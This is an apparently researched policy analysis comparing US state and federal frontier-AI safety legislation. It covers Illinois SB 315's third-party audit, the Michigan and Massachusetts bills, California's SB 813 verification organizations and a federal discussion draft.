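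OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315 after backing rival Illinois bills earlier that spring. Neither Shaw Local nor WTOP explains how the rival bills gave way to a single text. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* credits a "sudden change of heart" by a key voice in the debate, apparently OpenAI.

Secure AI Project, one of the sponsors of SB 53, also worked on the Illinois bill. WTOP describes its policy director, Scott Wisor, as one of the advocates who helped shape the bill. He testified that three leading companies had found in their own safety evaluations that their models could meaningfully help someone build a biological weapon. According to Shaw Local, the later May amendments reflected requests from Secure AI, Anthropic, Senate Republicans and the state's emergency management agency. These reports are fairly good evidence that the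 group influenced the final text, but they don't show which changes it asked for or who wrote the May 11 version.

### What came from California and New York

The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), the May 11 text, already contained the core that the other two laws share: the thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, the four kinds of critical safety incident, and the duty to publish a safety framework. Its definition of catastrophic risk matches New York's word for word, apart from number formatting.

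New York had copied California, so most of this wording could have come from either state. A few clauses clearly follow New York, including the maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The later amendments added New York's registration rules, including the disclosure statement, the fees and the penalty of $1,000 a day for failing to file. The New York and Illinois laws both apply that penalty to anyone who operates a "large frontier model", a term neither law defines. Illinois's drafters almost certainly copied this mistake with the rest of the clause.

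SB 315 copies only part of New York's text. It requires companies to renew the disclosure statement every year instead of every two years. It also leaves out New York's requirement to describe safety plans "in detail" and the broad power to make rules that New York gives its office.

The final text of SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, as New York does, rather than the 15 days California allows. It keeps the other two states' 24-hour deadline for imminent danger. The May 11 version set the same deadlines.

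The law takes effect in stages, which may explain why WTOP gives its effective date as 2028 while Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* gives it as 2027. Registration begins on January 1, 2027. The transparency reports, incident reports and employee protections begin then too, because the law gives no later date for them. The duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor begin a year later. In 2027, a large developer must therefore summarize risk assessments carried out under a framework that Illinois does not yet require. This should cause few problems, since California already requires the same companies to have one.

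### How the audit works

Only large frontier developers must be audited. A company that qualifies after the start of 2028 gets 90 days before the duty applies. The law sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so the public may not see the first reports until 2029.

The auditor checks compliance with the part of the law that covers safety frameworks, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and misleading statements. Incident reporting is in a different part, so the audit covers it only through any commitments about incidents in the company's framework. The auditor must have access to all material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted documents, but the company can restrict note-taking and copying and require the auditor to read the documents on its premises.

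The audit provisions changed a good deal in the ten days between Edly-Allen's filing and the Senate vote.

| Subject | May 11 text | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| First year | 2027 | 2028 |
| Standard | Best practices | Generally accepted auditing standards and best practices |
| Auditor's qualifications | None | Demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety |
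| Independence | No detailed rules | No financial interest in either direction; no payment that depends on the result |
| Faults the report must describe | Any instances of noncompliance found | Material deviations, with an explanation of each |
| Publication | Redacted report | Redacted report and a summary, within 30 days of receiving it |
| State officials' access to the report | Redactions only where federal law requires them | Redactions also for trade secrets, security and public safety |

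The qualifications clearly respond to an objection from the Senate Republican leader, John Curran, who said at the committee hearing on May 13 that he saw nothing in the bill to stop his next-door neighbor from being an auditor. The final law would exclude most people, but it still lets the company choose its auditor. Illinois neither licenses nor lists auditors, though companies might find one in the registry that California created that September.

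The last row of the table shows a loss for the state. The May 11 text would have let officials request a nearly complete report, but now the company makes the initial decision about what to redact. The attorney general might still get the full version during an investigation. The law exempts unredacted reports that the state holds from public records requests, so its drafters evidently expected officials to have some.

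Suppose a company promises in its framework not to release any new model until it has finished testing whether the model could help someone make biological weapons. It then releases one model while the tests are still running. The auditor compares the testing and release dates, reports a material deviation, includes the company's explanation and recommends a fix. The company must publish the redacted report, and the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million because the company broke its own framework. Without an audit, the state might never have learned that the model was released before testing was finished. But if the company had promised testing only "where appropriate", the auditor might have found nothing wrong.

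Wisor told WTOP much the same thing, that a company can do everything its framework promises and still release a risky model. As a next step, he wanted outside evaluators to judge the models themselves. The Illinois audit does not evaluate models, and even a very critical report would not stop a release.

New York requires no audit, although WTOP reported that it requires a single one when a developer first becomes large enough for the law to cover it. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires only the same disclosures about outside evaluators as California's law, and a company can comply by truthfully reporting very little. Latham & Watkins, a law firm, likewise found "no analog in California or New York law" for the Illinois audit.

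Reports on earlier versions of the RAISE Act may have added to the confusion. eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act* listed third-party audits among the duties in the June 2025 bill, although legislators had already removed them. A separate New York Senate bill, S. 10373, would add a third-party assessment to the amended law and let companies choose their own verifier until 2029.

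### "Reverse federalism"

OpenAI calls its strategy "reverse federalism", according to MultiState. A few large states pass matching laws without waiting for Congress to set a national rule, and companies follow them everywhere because separate safety programs for each state would make little sense. Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told an Illinois Senate committee in April that the federal government was still well placed to lead on frontier safety, but that Illinois, California and New York could create a "de facto national direction of travel" by aligning their laws.

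The three states have about 20% of the country's population, but their legislators estimate that they make up about 40% of its AI market. A company that wants to sell in California has to publish its framework online, where people in every other state can read it too, so the estimate matters less than it seems.

The strategy benefits OpenAI because it had to comply with SB 53 anyway. A second or third law with the same text costs it little, while an unrelated Illinois law could have cost much more. A shared text also gives other legislators a ready-made alternative to a stricter bill of their own. Anthropic's representatives attended the signing. The company had earlier argued for SB 53 on the grounds that competition can erode voluntary safety programs. That argument applies at least as well to audits, because a careful company gains when its rivals have to prove that they keep their promises.

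Some people outside the industry also liked the common core. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Jon Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab was more worried about what the states would do next. He told Shaw Local that the laws could lead to stronger ones or lock in "relatively modest" standards for the long term.

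Lawyers disagree about whether the states have built a common standard. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a core template that all three states share, while *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an "emerging patchwork". Davis Wright Tremaine's description is more accurate for the documents developers publish, since one framework and one transparency report should satisfy all three states with minor changes. Deadlines, registrations and fees differ from state to state.

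### The objections to audits

Jeremy Kudon, who runs the American Innovators Network, the industry group that had campaigned against the RAISE Act, complained about the patchwork of state laws. He said the audit requirement broke the principle that three states would all follow the same framework in the first year of such laws. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill even though they would have to pay for audits.

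Kudon was right that the audit departs from the template, but it does not conflict with California's or New York's law. A company can hire one auditor, publish one report and change nothing else. Because the three states' transparency rules are so similar, California and New York officials could also learn a lot from that report about whether the company was obeying their laws. Illinois may thus have given the whole country an audit requirement. This is how reverse federalism is supposed to work, but the idea is less attractive to companies when any state can add a duty that the others must accept.

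Illinois also tried to preserve its audit requirement under any future federal standard. The May 11 text would have let companies follow an approved federal rule instead of the state's incident reporting rules. The final law lets them substitute federal rules for the state's more broadly, but only if the federal rules require independent audits at least as strict as Illinois's.

Ninia Linero of TechNet, a trade group for technology executives, made a better objection when she told the committee on May 20 that the bill would make private auditors reach "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certifications. The amendments had by then clarified who could do an audit, but she was still unsatisfied. The reference to "generally accepted auditing standards" does not help much either, because the phrase comes from financial auditing. Accountants have spent decades working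 out what it means there, and no comparable body of rules exists for frontier AI.

The audit's narrow scope partly makes up for the field's limited expertise, because checking whether a company ran the tests it promised takes much less judgment than deciding whether its model is safe. Auditors will still face some hard calls, such as whether a company has "substantially complied" with a vaguely written promise. The delay until 2028 also helps. MultiState pointed out that it gives the field about a year and a half to develop the expertise and infrastructure. That is still a short time to create a profession.

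The legislators who carried the bill gave fairly general replies. Edly-Allen said the audits were meant to ensure compliance. Representative Daniel Didech, who carried it in the House, compared AI with cars, electricity and air travel, which governments had made safer without banning them. He also said the dangers were not theoretical, citing an AI-inspired mass shooting and the use of AI to attack a water utility. These were poor examples for this law, because a shooting by someone who had talked to a chatbot does not fit any of its three categories of catastrophic risk, and an attack on a utility would count only if an AI system carried it out with no meaningful human oversight and caused enormous harm.

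Kudon also complained that startups would have to spend scarce money on lawyers, lobbyists and audits. The $500 million threshold addresses most of this, since no company below it needs an audit. He replied that $500 million was "actually not that much money" in a fast-growing industry, and that smaller firms could meet the definition of a frontier developer by adapting someone else's model.

The final wording makes that second worry a little more reasonable. The May 11 text, like New York's law, covered only a developer that had itself used, or intended to use, more than 10^26 operations. The final law drops those words, and its threshold counts the original training run together with any later fine-tuning. A court would probably still not treat a startup as a frontier developer for making small changes to a large open model. If it did, the startup would have to produce basic transparency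 reports and incident reports, but would not need an audit.

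## Bills in Michigan, Massachusetts and other states

Michigan's HB 4668 and Massachusetts's S. 2630 have similar aims, but their drafters started from different texts. HB 4668 repeats most of an Illinois bill that failed in April 2025, and S. 2630 repeats most of California's SB 53. The state bills fall only partly into two groups, an older, stricter one and a newer one based on California's law, because the groups share some wording and later bills combine text from both.

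### Michigan's HB 4668

Representative Sarah Lightner, a Republican, introduced HB 4668 on June 24, 2025, two weeks before Wiener added transparency duties to SB 53. The Michigan Legislature's *House Bill No. 4668* (2025) would require a large developer to write, publish and follow a safety and security protocol on twelve subjects, including the level of risk the developer considers intolerable, how it tests its models and what it would do if a disaster were imminent. As with SB 53, the developer would set its own standards.

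The bill would require more disclosure than SB 53 does. Every 90 days the developer would publish the conclusions of its risk assessments. If the risks had changed since the last report, it would also have to describe the capabilities of its most dangerous model, even if it had never released that model. An independent auditor would check each year whether the developer had followed its protocol, and would list any passages too unclear to check. That list would help expose the kind of vague promises that could make an audit under Illinois's SB 315 ineffective.

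Michigan's bill would let the attorney general seek up to $1 million for each violation of its protocol, reporting or audit duties, but would give victims no new right to compensation. This is narrower than the liability described in Bloomberg Government's *Michigan Bipartisan Bill to Restrict Advanced AI Faces Gridlock* (2025), which reported that Michigan could become the first state to make technology companies liable for preventing AI-enabled cyberattacks and similar threats. The attorney general could also ask a court to stop activities that presented an imminent risk of catastrophe, even if the company had fully followed its protocol, whereas SB 53 provides only for fines.

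A company counts as a large developer if it has used at least $5 million worth of computing to develop a single model and at least $100 million worth on its models in the past 12 months. A company that trained one model for $80 million in March and another for $30 million in October would qualify. A company that trained 26 models for $4 million each would not, because no single model reached $5 million. A company that trained a $300 million model and then did nothing but sell it for more than a year would no longer be covered, although the model would be just as dangerous as before.

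CSIS suggests that the tests were aimed at DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that reportedly cost only $6 million. But a developer has to meet the $100 million test as well as the $5 million one, so the $5 million test cannot by itself cover a cheap model. Only adding up a year's costs might cover one, and only if a court counted the experiments that led to the final model. MIRS's *What Guardrails Are Needed For AI*, a report on a committee hearing, described the two tests as alternatives, a reading that would have covered many more companies.

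### The Illinois bill behind it

Daniel Didech, who later carried SB 315 in the Illinois House, had proposed a very similar bill, HB 3506, earlier in 2025. He amended it twice, and the table compares his three versions with Lightner's bill.

| Subject | Illinois, as introduced | Illinois, March 18 | Illinois, April 8 | Michigan, June 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of a model costing $100 million | Developers that pass both spending tests | Same as March | Same as March |
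| Public risk reports | Every 90 days | Every 90 days | Every 180 days | Every 90 days |
| Audit report | Published | Published | Kept for the attorney general to inspect | Published |
| Auditor's expertise | No requirement | Corporate compliance and model safety | Same as March | Same as March |
| Escape from human control | A separate type of critical risk | Not a separate type | Not a separate type | Not a separate type |
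| Factors for judging a developer's negligence | Included | Included | Included | Left out |

CSIS groups HB 3506 with the Michigan bill because of the spending tests, but that grouping fits only Didech's amended versions. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to House Bill 3506* (2025), filed on March 18, is the closest to Michigan's text. Both list the same twelve subjects for the protocol, in the same order and almost the same words. Both also require each report to cover the period from 120 to 30 days before publication, which two drafters are unlikely to have chosen independently.

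One clause suggests that the Michigan drafters were reworking a finished text. Under the Illinois bill, a harm inflicted by another person counts against the developer only if the developer made it substantially easier or more likely. In the Michigan bill, this limit appears as the fourth item in a list of dangerous incidents, after weapons, cyberattacks and crimes committed by a model. It makes little sense there, and a court might doubt whether it still limits the other three.

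Lightner's drafters may have copied the Illinois bill, or both states may have used a draft from an outside source. The Illinois General Assembly's second *Amendment to House Bill 3506* (2025) had been public for eleven weeks when Lightner introduced her bill. Someone copying from Illinois would normally take the latest version, unless they preferred the stricter earlier one. An advocacy group with its own draft would have had good reason to offer the stricter text, so the use of that text in Lightner's bill is modest evidence of an outside source.

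Secure AI Project seems the group most likely to have drafted the Michigan bill. Its analyst Andrew Doris testified for the bill, and the group also sponsored SB 53 and worked on SB 315. Daniel Kroth of the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment, a research group, also testified for it. None of this shows that either group wrote the bill.

There is better evidence of an older source. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act*, HB 3506 as introduced, uses the terms "covered models and covered model derivatives" in its definition of an employee but never defines them. They come from SB 1047, the vetoed California bill. Somebody evidently adapted part of that bill and overlooked this phrase. Didech's March amendment removed it.

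Michigan's drafters left out one important part of HB 3506, a list of factors for courts to consider when deciding whether a developer had been negligent. These included the quality of the developer's protocol and how its precautions compared with those of other developers. Without this list, HB 4668 is of little use in a victim's lawsuit. Michigan legislator Douglas Wozniak asked at the hearing who would be legally responsible if an AI system reprogrammed itself to commit a crime. Kroth answered that the company could be held accountable, but it would have to be under another law.

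### Massachusetts changes its source

Senator Barry Finegold's first Massachusetts bill, S. 37, filed in January 2025, resembled the older bills. It set penalties of 5% to 15% of a model's training cost, according to BillTrack50, a legislative database. The RAISE Act had similar rates when Bores introduced it seven weeks later. The similarity might be a coincidence, or both bills might have been based on the same draft.

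In October 2025, soon after Newsom signed SB 53, a committee of the Massachusetts Legislature replaced Finegold's text with S. 2630, *An Act promoting economic development with emerging artificial intelligence models and safety* (2025). The new bill follows SB 53 almost sentence by sentence, including the $500 million revenue threshold, the four kinds of critical safety incident and the 15 days for reporting them. It gives the attorney general the jobs that California divides among several agencies, and it adds a fund to support AI companies and research.

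The committee adapted the text hastily. It kept California's word "subdivision" where Massachusetts normally uses "subsection", and it left out a section heading, so the lettering restarts at (a) halfway through. The new AI fund depends on revenue estimates certified by the "secretary of elder affairs", a phrase that must be left over from another Massachusetts law.

The Massachusetts bill renames CalCompute as MassCompute. MassCompute is a public computing cluster that a consortium would plan, and the attorney general would consult it on whether to update the law's definitions. Agency Checklists (2025), a local insurance news site, relayed a misleading description from Senator Michael Moore's office, which presented MassCompute as a body of experts that would help the attorney general create AI regulations.

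In July 2026 the Massachusetts Senate added a version of the California text to a $575.4 million economic development bill. At first the bill only set up a commission to study mandatory audits, among other questions, according to the Senate's *Fact Sheet & Highlights*. Senator Rush then proposed an amendment that went well beyond any enacted state law.

The Massachusetts Legislature's *Text of amendment (471)* (2026) includes an annual compliance audit that closely follows the one in Illinois's SB 315, which Pritzker had signed 17 days earlier. Both use the same auditing standards, let companies limit note-taking in the same way and give them 30 days to publish the results. But the amendment also makes large developers hire outsiders to evaluate the models themselves at least every 120 days. Scott Wisor of Secure AI Project had called for this as the next step after Illinois.

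An evaluator would get access to the company's most capable models and could question its staff. It would assess each type of catastrophic risk and how far the models could automate AI research. The company would have to produce a new risk report at least every 180 days, and the evaluator would review the latest one and state whether it disagreed with the conclusions. The evaluator would then publish its own report, with limited redactions.

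Suppose a company concludes that its new model adds little to the risk of a biological attack, and the evaluator finds that the company's tests were too easy. An auditor under SB 315 could only confirm that the company had run the tests it promised. Under the Massachusetts amendment, the public would learn that an independent expert thought the conclusion was wrong, though the company could keep selling the model.

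Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill* (2026) reported that the Senate passed the package just after midnight on July 24. Accounts in September described the Senate's bill as including evaluations every four months, so Rush's amendment had evidently survived. In the House, Representative Cusack offered an "AI Transparency" amendment that opens with the same definitions as Rush's.

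The amendment also divided OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both supported SB 315. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* says that OpenAI and Google opposed the Massachusetts rules, while Anthropic, Encode and Secure AI Project backed them. OpenAI told lawmakers to consider an annual audit like the one in Illinois and warned against "fragmented oversight". It had promoted matching state laws a few months earlier, and was now using the Illinois law to argue against a stronger one.

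### Other bills with a visible link

Two other Illinois bills from 2026 drew on California law. HB 4799 had the same title as California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, and proposed a public computing cluster called "ILCompute", according to *AI Safety Measures Act* (2026), a summary by the county association ISACo. SB 3312, the Illinois General Assembly's *AI Safety Measures Act*, also used California's terms but would have sent incident reports to the state's emergency management agency. It went back to the Senate's Assignments committee on May 22, the day after the Senate passed SB 315, which left the legislature with no need for it.

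Minnesota's HF 4532, from March 2026, seems to be based on the RAISE Act as New York's legislature first passed it. A summary on track.mn, a bill-tracking site, lists among the bill's terms safety protocols, tests that others can repeat, and "unreasonable risk of critical harm," an idea Hochul had agreed to drop from the RAISE Act three months earlier. The Minnesota bill would also let people harmed by AI sue for damages. The site lists only one version of the text, which suggests the bill did not get far.

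### Two families, or one

The older bills are stricter only in some ways, and those ways differ from bill to bill. Michigan's is stricter about audits, public risk reports, test records and the attorney general's power to go to court. Its maximum fine is the same as SB 53's, and it does not require incident reporting. A company's protocol only has to say when the company would choose to report. The Minnesota bill apparently keeps New York's limit on releasing dangerous models, which HB 3506 and HB 4668 never had.

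The families also share wording. HB 3506 defined a safety protocol as a set of "documented technical and organizational protocols", and S. 2630 uses the same phrase, taken from SB 53, for a frontier AI framework. Both bills require a company that redacts a document to "describe the character and justification of the redaction", unless the description would reveal too much. Didech's bill contained this wording by March 2025, at least three months before Wiener added safety plans to SB 53, so either California borrowed from Illinois or both drew on an older source. CSIS found that many of the same civil society groups worked on the state bills and that key legislators coordinated their efforts, so a common source would not be surprising.

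The distinction is still useful for bills filed in 2025. It had become much less useful by the summer of 2026, when the strictest bill close to passing was Massachusetts's, which was based on California's text.

### Why the bills stalled or moved

HB 4668 had bipartisan support, and its Republican author, Lightner, chaired the Judiciary Committee, which approved it on September 11, 2025, according to the Michigan Legislature's *Journal of the House* (2025). A week later the House sent it to another committee. LegiPlex, a bill-tracking service, showed no further action by June 2026, when CSIS judged that the bill was not close to final approval.

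Michigan's legislature meets for most of the year, so the bill did not stall for lack of time. Democrats controlled the Michigan Senate, but divided government does not fully explain the outcome, because the bill stalled in the House, where Lightner's own party had the majority. Federal pressure may have mattered more to Republicans. The White House's July 2025 AI plan proposed considering a state's AI rules when awarding federal money, and Kelly Breen, a Democrat, asked at the hearing about conflict with the Trump administration. But President Trump's order against state AI laws came in December, when the bill had already been stuck for months.

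Local opposition was another obstacle. The free-market Mackinac Center, in *AI bills in Michigan House follow heavy handed and punitive regulatory approach*, predicted that HB 4668 and Lightner's companion bill on AI crime would drive AI development out of the state, probably to Asia. This objection to HB 4668 was weak because the bill applies to large developers without specifying where they must be based. The companion bill was easier to criticize because it would create an eight-year felony for using AI in any crime, which Breen pointed out could cover a prank call to a bar.

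Illinois's HB 3506 failed because it missed a deadline. The House sent it back to the Rules Committee under the rule for such bills, three days after Didech's second amendment. A year later he succeeded with SB 315, which had two enacted laws as precedents and the support of OpenAI and Anthropic.

Massachusetts legislators greatly improved the AI rules' chances by putting them in a spending bill that many members wanted. Finegold, who had written the original AI bill, helped steer the package through the Senate. New legislative rules also gave legislators more time. They previously had to finish major bills by July 31, but this session they only had to send a bill by that date to a conference committee, where members of both houses negotiate a final text.

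Negotiators have until January 5, 2027, to agree and hold a vote, according to NEPM's *Pre-holiday crunch* (2026). In mid-November there was little sign of how the talks were going. If they take until then, negotiators will have to correct the Senate's text, under which audits and evaluations would start on January 1 for companies that already qualify. They could also keep the California core and cut the evaluations, much as California's legislators dropped audits from SB 53.

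## Independent verification organizations, from California's SB 813 to Congress

An independent verification organization, or IVO, is a private body that a government approves to assess AI risks or check developers' compliance. California created this category with SB 813, which Newsom signed on September 9, 2026. Three months earlier, two members of Congress had used the same term in a draft federal bill, but their IVOs would conduct mandatory audits of the largest developers.

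### Who proposed SB 813

State Senator Jerry McNerney carried SB 813, and a nonprofit called Fathom sponsored it. In the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), staff called Fathom "an entity with hopes of becoming an MRO". MRO stands for multistakeholder regulatory organization, the bill's first name for a verifier. Fathom told the committee that it was one of only a handful of organizations likely to qualify.

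Fathom may well have drafted the first version, but the committee analyses don't show that it did. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom as the bill's "source", meaning its sponsor. The bill set up the kind of organization Fathom wanted to become, which is good evidence that the idea was Fathom's, but McNerney's staff or the state's lawyers could have written the text.

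McNerney later said the law codified one of the main recommendations of Newsom's expert group (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). But the group's final report came out almost three months after the March 2025 version of SB 813, so that version could have drawn only on the group's earlier draft.

### From a legal shield to a piece of evidence

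Under the March 2025 text, the attorney general would have approved at least one MRO to certify AI models and applications. Certification would have been an affirmative defense in lawsuits over injury or property damage. A defendant who showed that the product was validly certified at the time would have escaped liability, even for carelessness, but not for intentional misconduct. The law firm Pillsbury called this a "certification shield".

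The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff used an example about self-driving cars to show how far the shield reached. A company buys a certified AI application for its fleet, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. One of them kills a pedestrian. The family could not have recovered damages from the company or the developer, and the most severe consequence under the bill would have been the MRO losing its designation.

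McNerney agreed to replace the defense with a rebuttable presumption that a certified developer had taken due care. A court would have assumed due care unless the family's evidence showed otherwise. The presumption protected only developers, so the family could still have sued the fleet's owner in the usual way.

By January 2026 the verifiers in the bill were called IVOs, and a new state commission would have chosen them. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses did not list the presumption among that version's provisions, but the costs section of its analysis, apparently left over from 2025, still mentioned it. IVOs could have certified products and adopted regulations, the latter a surprising power for private bodies.

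The bill changed again in June to have the commission write two sets of standards, one for meeting state law's minimum requirements and one for AI systems that substantially exceeded them. IVOs would apply the higher standards. On July 1, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), McNerney accepted an amendment that made an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. The signed law kept that wording but dropped the commission and its two sets of standards.

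The pedestrian's family could now sue both companies for negligence, and an audit would be one piece of evidence. It might help the family if the auditor had warned about the problem that killed their relative. The Consumer Attorneys of California argued in 2025 that courts could already consider whether a company had followed meaningful outside standards, so the clause may not change much. By July 2026, the attorneys and the other consumer groups that had fought the shield were no longer registered opponents.

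Removing the commission left a gap in the liability clause, which applies to audits performed under a standard "identified under this chapter". Under the July version of the bill, the commission would have published such standards. The signed law only requires a state agency to identify and consider existing standards while it writes the criteria for IVOs. A court may have to decide whether a standard counts as "identified" just because the agency considered it.

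### How an organization gets approved and how a developer uses it

The signed text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, gives the Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028, to publish its application requirements and criteria. (GovBuddy's summary is out of date and still describes the commission.) Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) moved that deadline up to May 1, 2027. Neither document sets a deadline for the agency to approve the first IVO.

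To become an independent verification organization, a hypothetical small testing firm called Redstart would send the agency its qualifications, the benchmarks and methods it plans to use, and documents that let the agency check its claims. The agency would have to consider at least whether Redstart can assess the risks of an AI system, has enough technical staff, manages conflicts of interest and is independent of the companies it assesses. Redstart could charge those companies reasonable market rates, but its fee could not depend on the result.

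Once approved, Redstart must report every year on its methods and on any changes to its governance or funding that affect its independence. The first report is due no sooner than 12 months after approval. The agency must write procedures for suspending or removing an IVO, taking account of problems such as false statements, conflicts of interest and poor cybersecurity.

A developer then decides whether to hire Redstart. The law gives Redstart no right to see the developer's models or documents, so the two have to agree on access and on what Redstart will test. After Redstart delivers its assessment, the developer can fix any problems it identifies or ignore them. SB 813 does not require either of them to publish the findings or send them to the state. A large frontier developer would still have to state in its SB 53 transparency report what part Redstart played in assessing a new model.

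The final law therefore gives developers little reason to volunteer for assessment. A favorable assessment might reassure customers and would help somewhat in court, but an unfavorable one could help the other side.

### The auditor registry

AB 1405, which Newsom signed the same day, covers AI auditors more broadly. As the Senate Judiciary Committee summarized it in April 2025, the bill would have let auditors enroll with the Government Operations Agency to perform state-required audits and given companies a central list for finding an auditor. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, describes the enacted version as a mandatory registry for anyone who conducts AI audits, with rules on independence and reporting that start in 2029. His post is an informal survey by a newcomer to the subject, but it is consistent with CIO Dive's shorter account. Asianet Newsable's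 *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* reported that the executive order requires the agency to finish key work on the registry by December 1, 2027.

AB 1405 creates a general register of AI auditors, and SB 813 adds a specialist qualification. SB 813 defines an IVO as an AI auditor that the agency has designated for its expertise in assessing risk, and the Assembly committee's staff called IVOs "effectively super-auditors". A firm like Redstart would register under AB 1405 and could then apply for IVO status under SB 813.

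SB 813 defines an AI auditor as someone who audits the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law, but a later clause lets an IVO register without doing compliance audits. A laboratory that only tests whether models can help make biological weapons may not meet the auditor definition, even though it is the kind of expert the law was meant to attract.

Neither law requires developers to get audits. California legislators had tried to require them in several earlier bills, including SB 53 and bills on companion chatbots and AI in health care, but either legislators removed the requirement or the governor vetoed the bill. The Assembly committee's staff found a possible reason in a letter from four business groups opposing AB 1405. The groups wanted independent, certified professionals who followed clear standards, and called the existing supply of AI auditing "virtually non-existent".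 Staff concluded that legislators had to decide who could audit and by what standards before requiring audits.

Two of those groups also objected to SB 813, which was meant to settle both questions. TechNet preferred established bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. The California Chamber of Commerce said seven commissioners could not know enough about fields as different as medicine, finance and transportation. The Chamber's criticism of the July version was fair. The signed law addresses it by using working groups instead, but it also leaves the state without its own standards for judging a model.

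### The federal draft

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act as a discussion draft in June 2026. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, it would require large frontier developers to hire an independent verification organization (IVO) licensed by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office that evaluates AI models. Twice a year, the IVO would check whether the developer was complying with the act and whether its safety framework and risk controls were adequate.

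The second task goes further than Illinois's compliance audit because a federal IVO could report that a company's promises were too weak even if the company had kept them all.

| Subject | SB 813, March 2025 | SB 813, signed | Federal draft, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves verifiers | Attorney general | Government Operations Agency | Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
| Must developers use one? | No | No | Yes, if they are large frontier developers |
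| What verifiers do | Certify models and applications | Assess risks | Check compliance and the adequacy of safeguards |
| Access to the company | Set by each verifier's plan | Set by agreement | Unredacted material, staff and records |
| Who receives the results | State gets combined information | No rule | The federal center |
| Legal effect | Defense against most injury and damage claims | Relevant evidence | Fines of up to $1 million a day for avoiding the audit |

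Under SB 813 a developer can refuse an IVO access, narrow its assignment or do without one. The federal draft would make using an IVO mandatory. The developer would have to open its records, and the Center could refer the IVO's findings to the attorney general. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) gives the penalty as $1 million per violation, but Roll Call's daily figure would cost a company far more if it stayed in violation. The Center's powers would end after three years, so the licensing system would lapse unless Congress renewed it.

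The federal drafters probably reused the concept, because SB 813 had used this unusual name since at least January. There is less evidence that they reused the text. In June, California's bill reserved IVOs for judging whether a system substantially exceeded the legal minimum, while the federal draft also had them check ordinary compliance. The Assembly committee's staff called the IVO "a concept shared with SB 813" without saying where Congress got it. Ohio had its own IVO proposal, HB 628, so California was not the only possible source.

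Anthropic published a related proposal the same month. Under it, evaluators would see a developer's most capable models, question the developer and say publicly whether they disagreed with its latest risk report. Senator Rush's Massachusetts amendment had all of these features, so its evaluators seem closer to those in Anthropic's proposal than to California's IVOs. Anthropic was not the only group asking for these features, though.

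### Expertise and capture

Supporters of private verification say government cannot keep up with AI alone. A group of academics and civil society experts told the Senate Judiciary Committee that independent experts could update safety standards as the technology changed while remaining accountable to government. Fathom compared IVOs with the Financial Accounting Standards Board, federal cybersecurity frameworks and the LEED ratings for green buildings. These are weak precedents. The accounting board writes rules but does not audit companies, and a federal agency writes the cybersecurity frameworks. LEED is closer, but an overly generous rating for a building does much less damage than one for a dangerous model.

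The committee's staff worried that verifiers would lower their standards to compete for clients. A coalition of consumer and technology groups called the bill a privatization of government authority, and pointed out that the attorney general would apparently have had to approve at least one MRO even if none was good enough. It also doubted that anyone except perhaps the sponsor could qualify.

The signed law addresses this by banning fees that depend on results and setting rules on independence. These measures should stop the most blatant abuses, but a developer that dislikes one IVO's conclusions can hire another the following year. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI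 labs so that the labs keep working with them. This testimony is better evidence than the staff's prediction because it comes from someone in the business who had little to gain by admitting it.

Industry groups complained of the opposite in 2025, saying the bill would shut companies out and leave standards to people who had never run AI products at scale. The final law requires the agency's working groups to include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. The engineers will bring knowledge the state lacks, but they will also help shape the criteria for choosing the people who assess their employers.

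Capture would have done the most harm under the first version of SB 813, when a lenient certificate could have barred victims from court. A lenient audit protects a developer much less now, because the other side can challenge it before a jury. The risk would grow again if audits became compulsory and officials relied on them instead of doing their own checks. J.B. Branch of Public Citizen, a consumer group, said the federal draft would be "just words on paper" without federal staff to enforce it. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, thought not relying on IVOs would be riskier. NetChoice was concerned about companies' trade secrets.

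Some proposals would make a verifier's income depend less on a developer's goodwill. Anthropic suggested government grants or a pooled fund. The experts who advised Newsom in November recommended that California license IVOs and consider having state officials assign them to developers. Assignment would most directly address the problem Saurous raised, because an IVO could not lose its next job by annoying a company. The experts' report also recommended that IVOs give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

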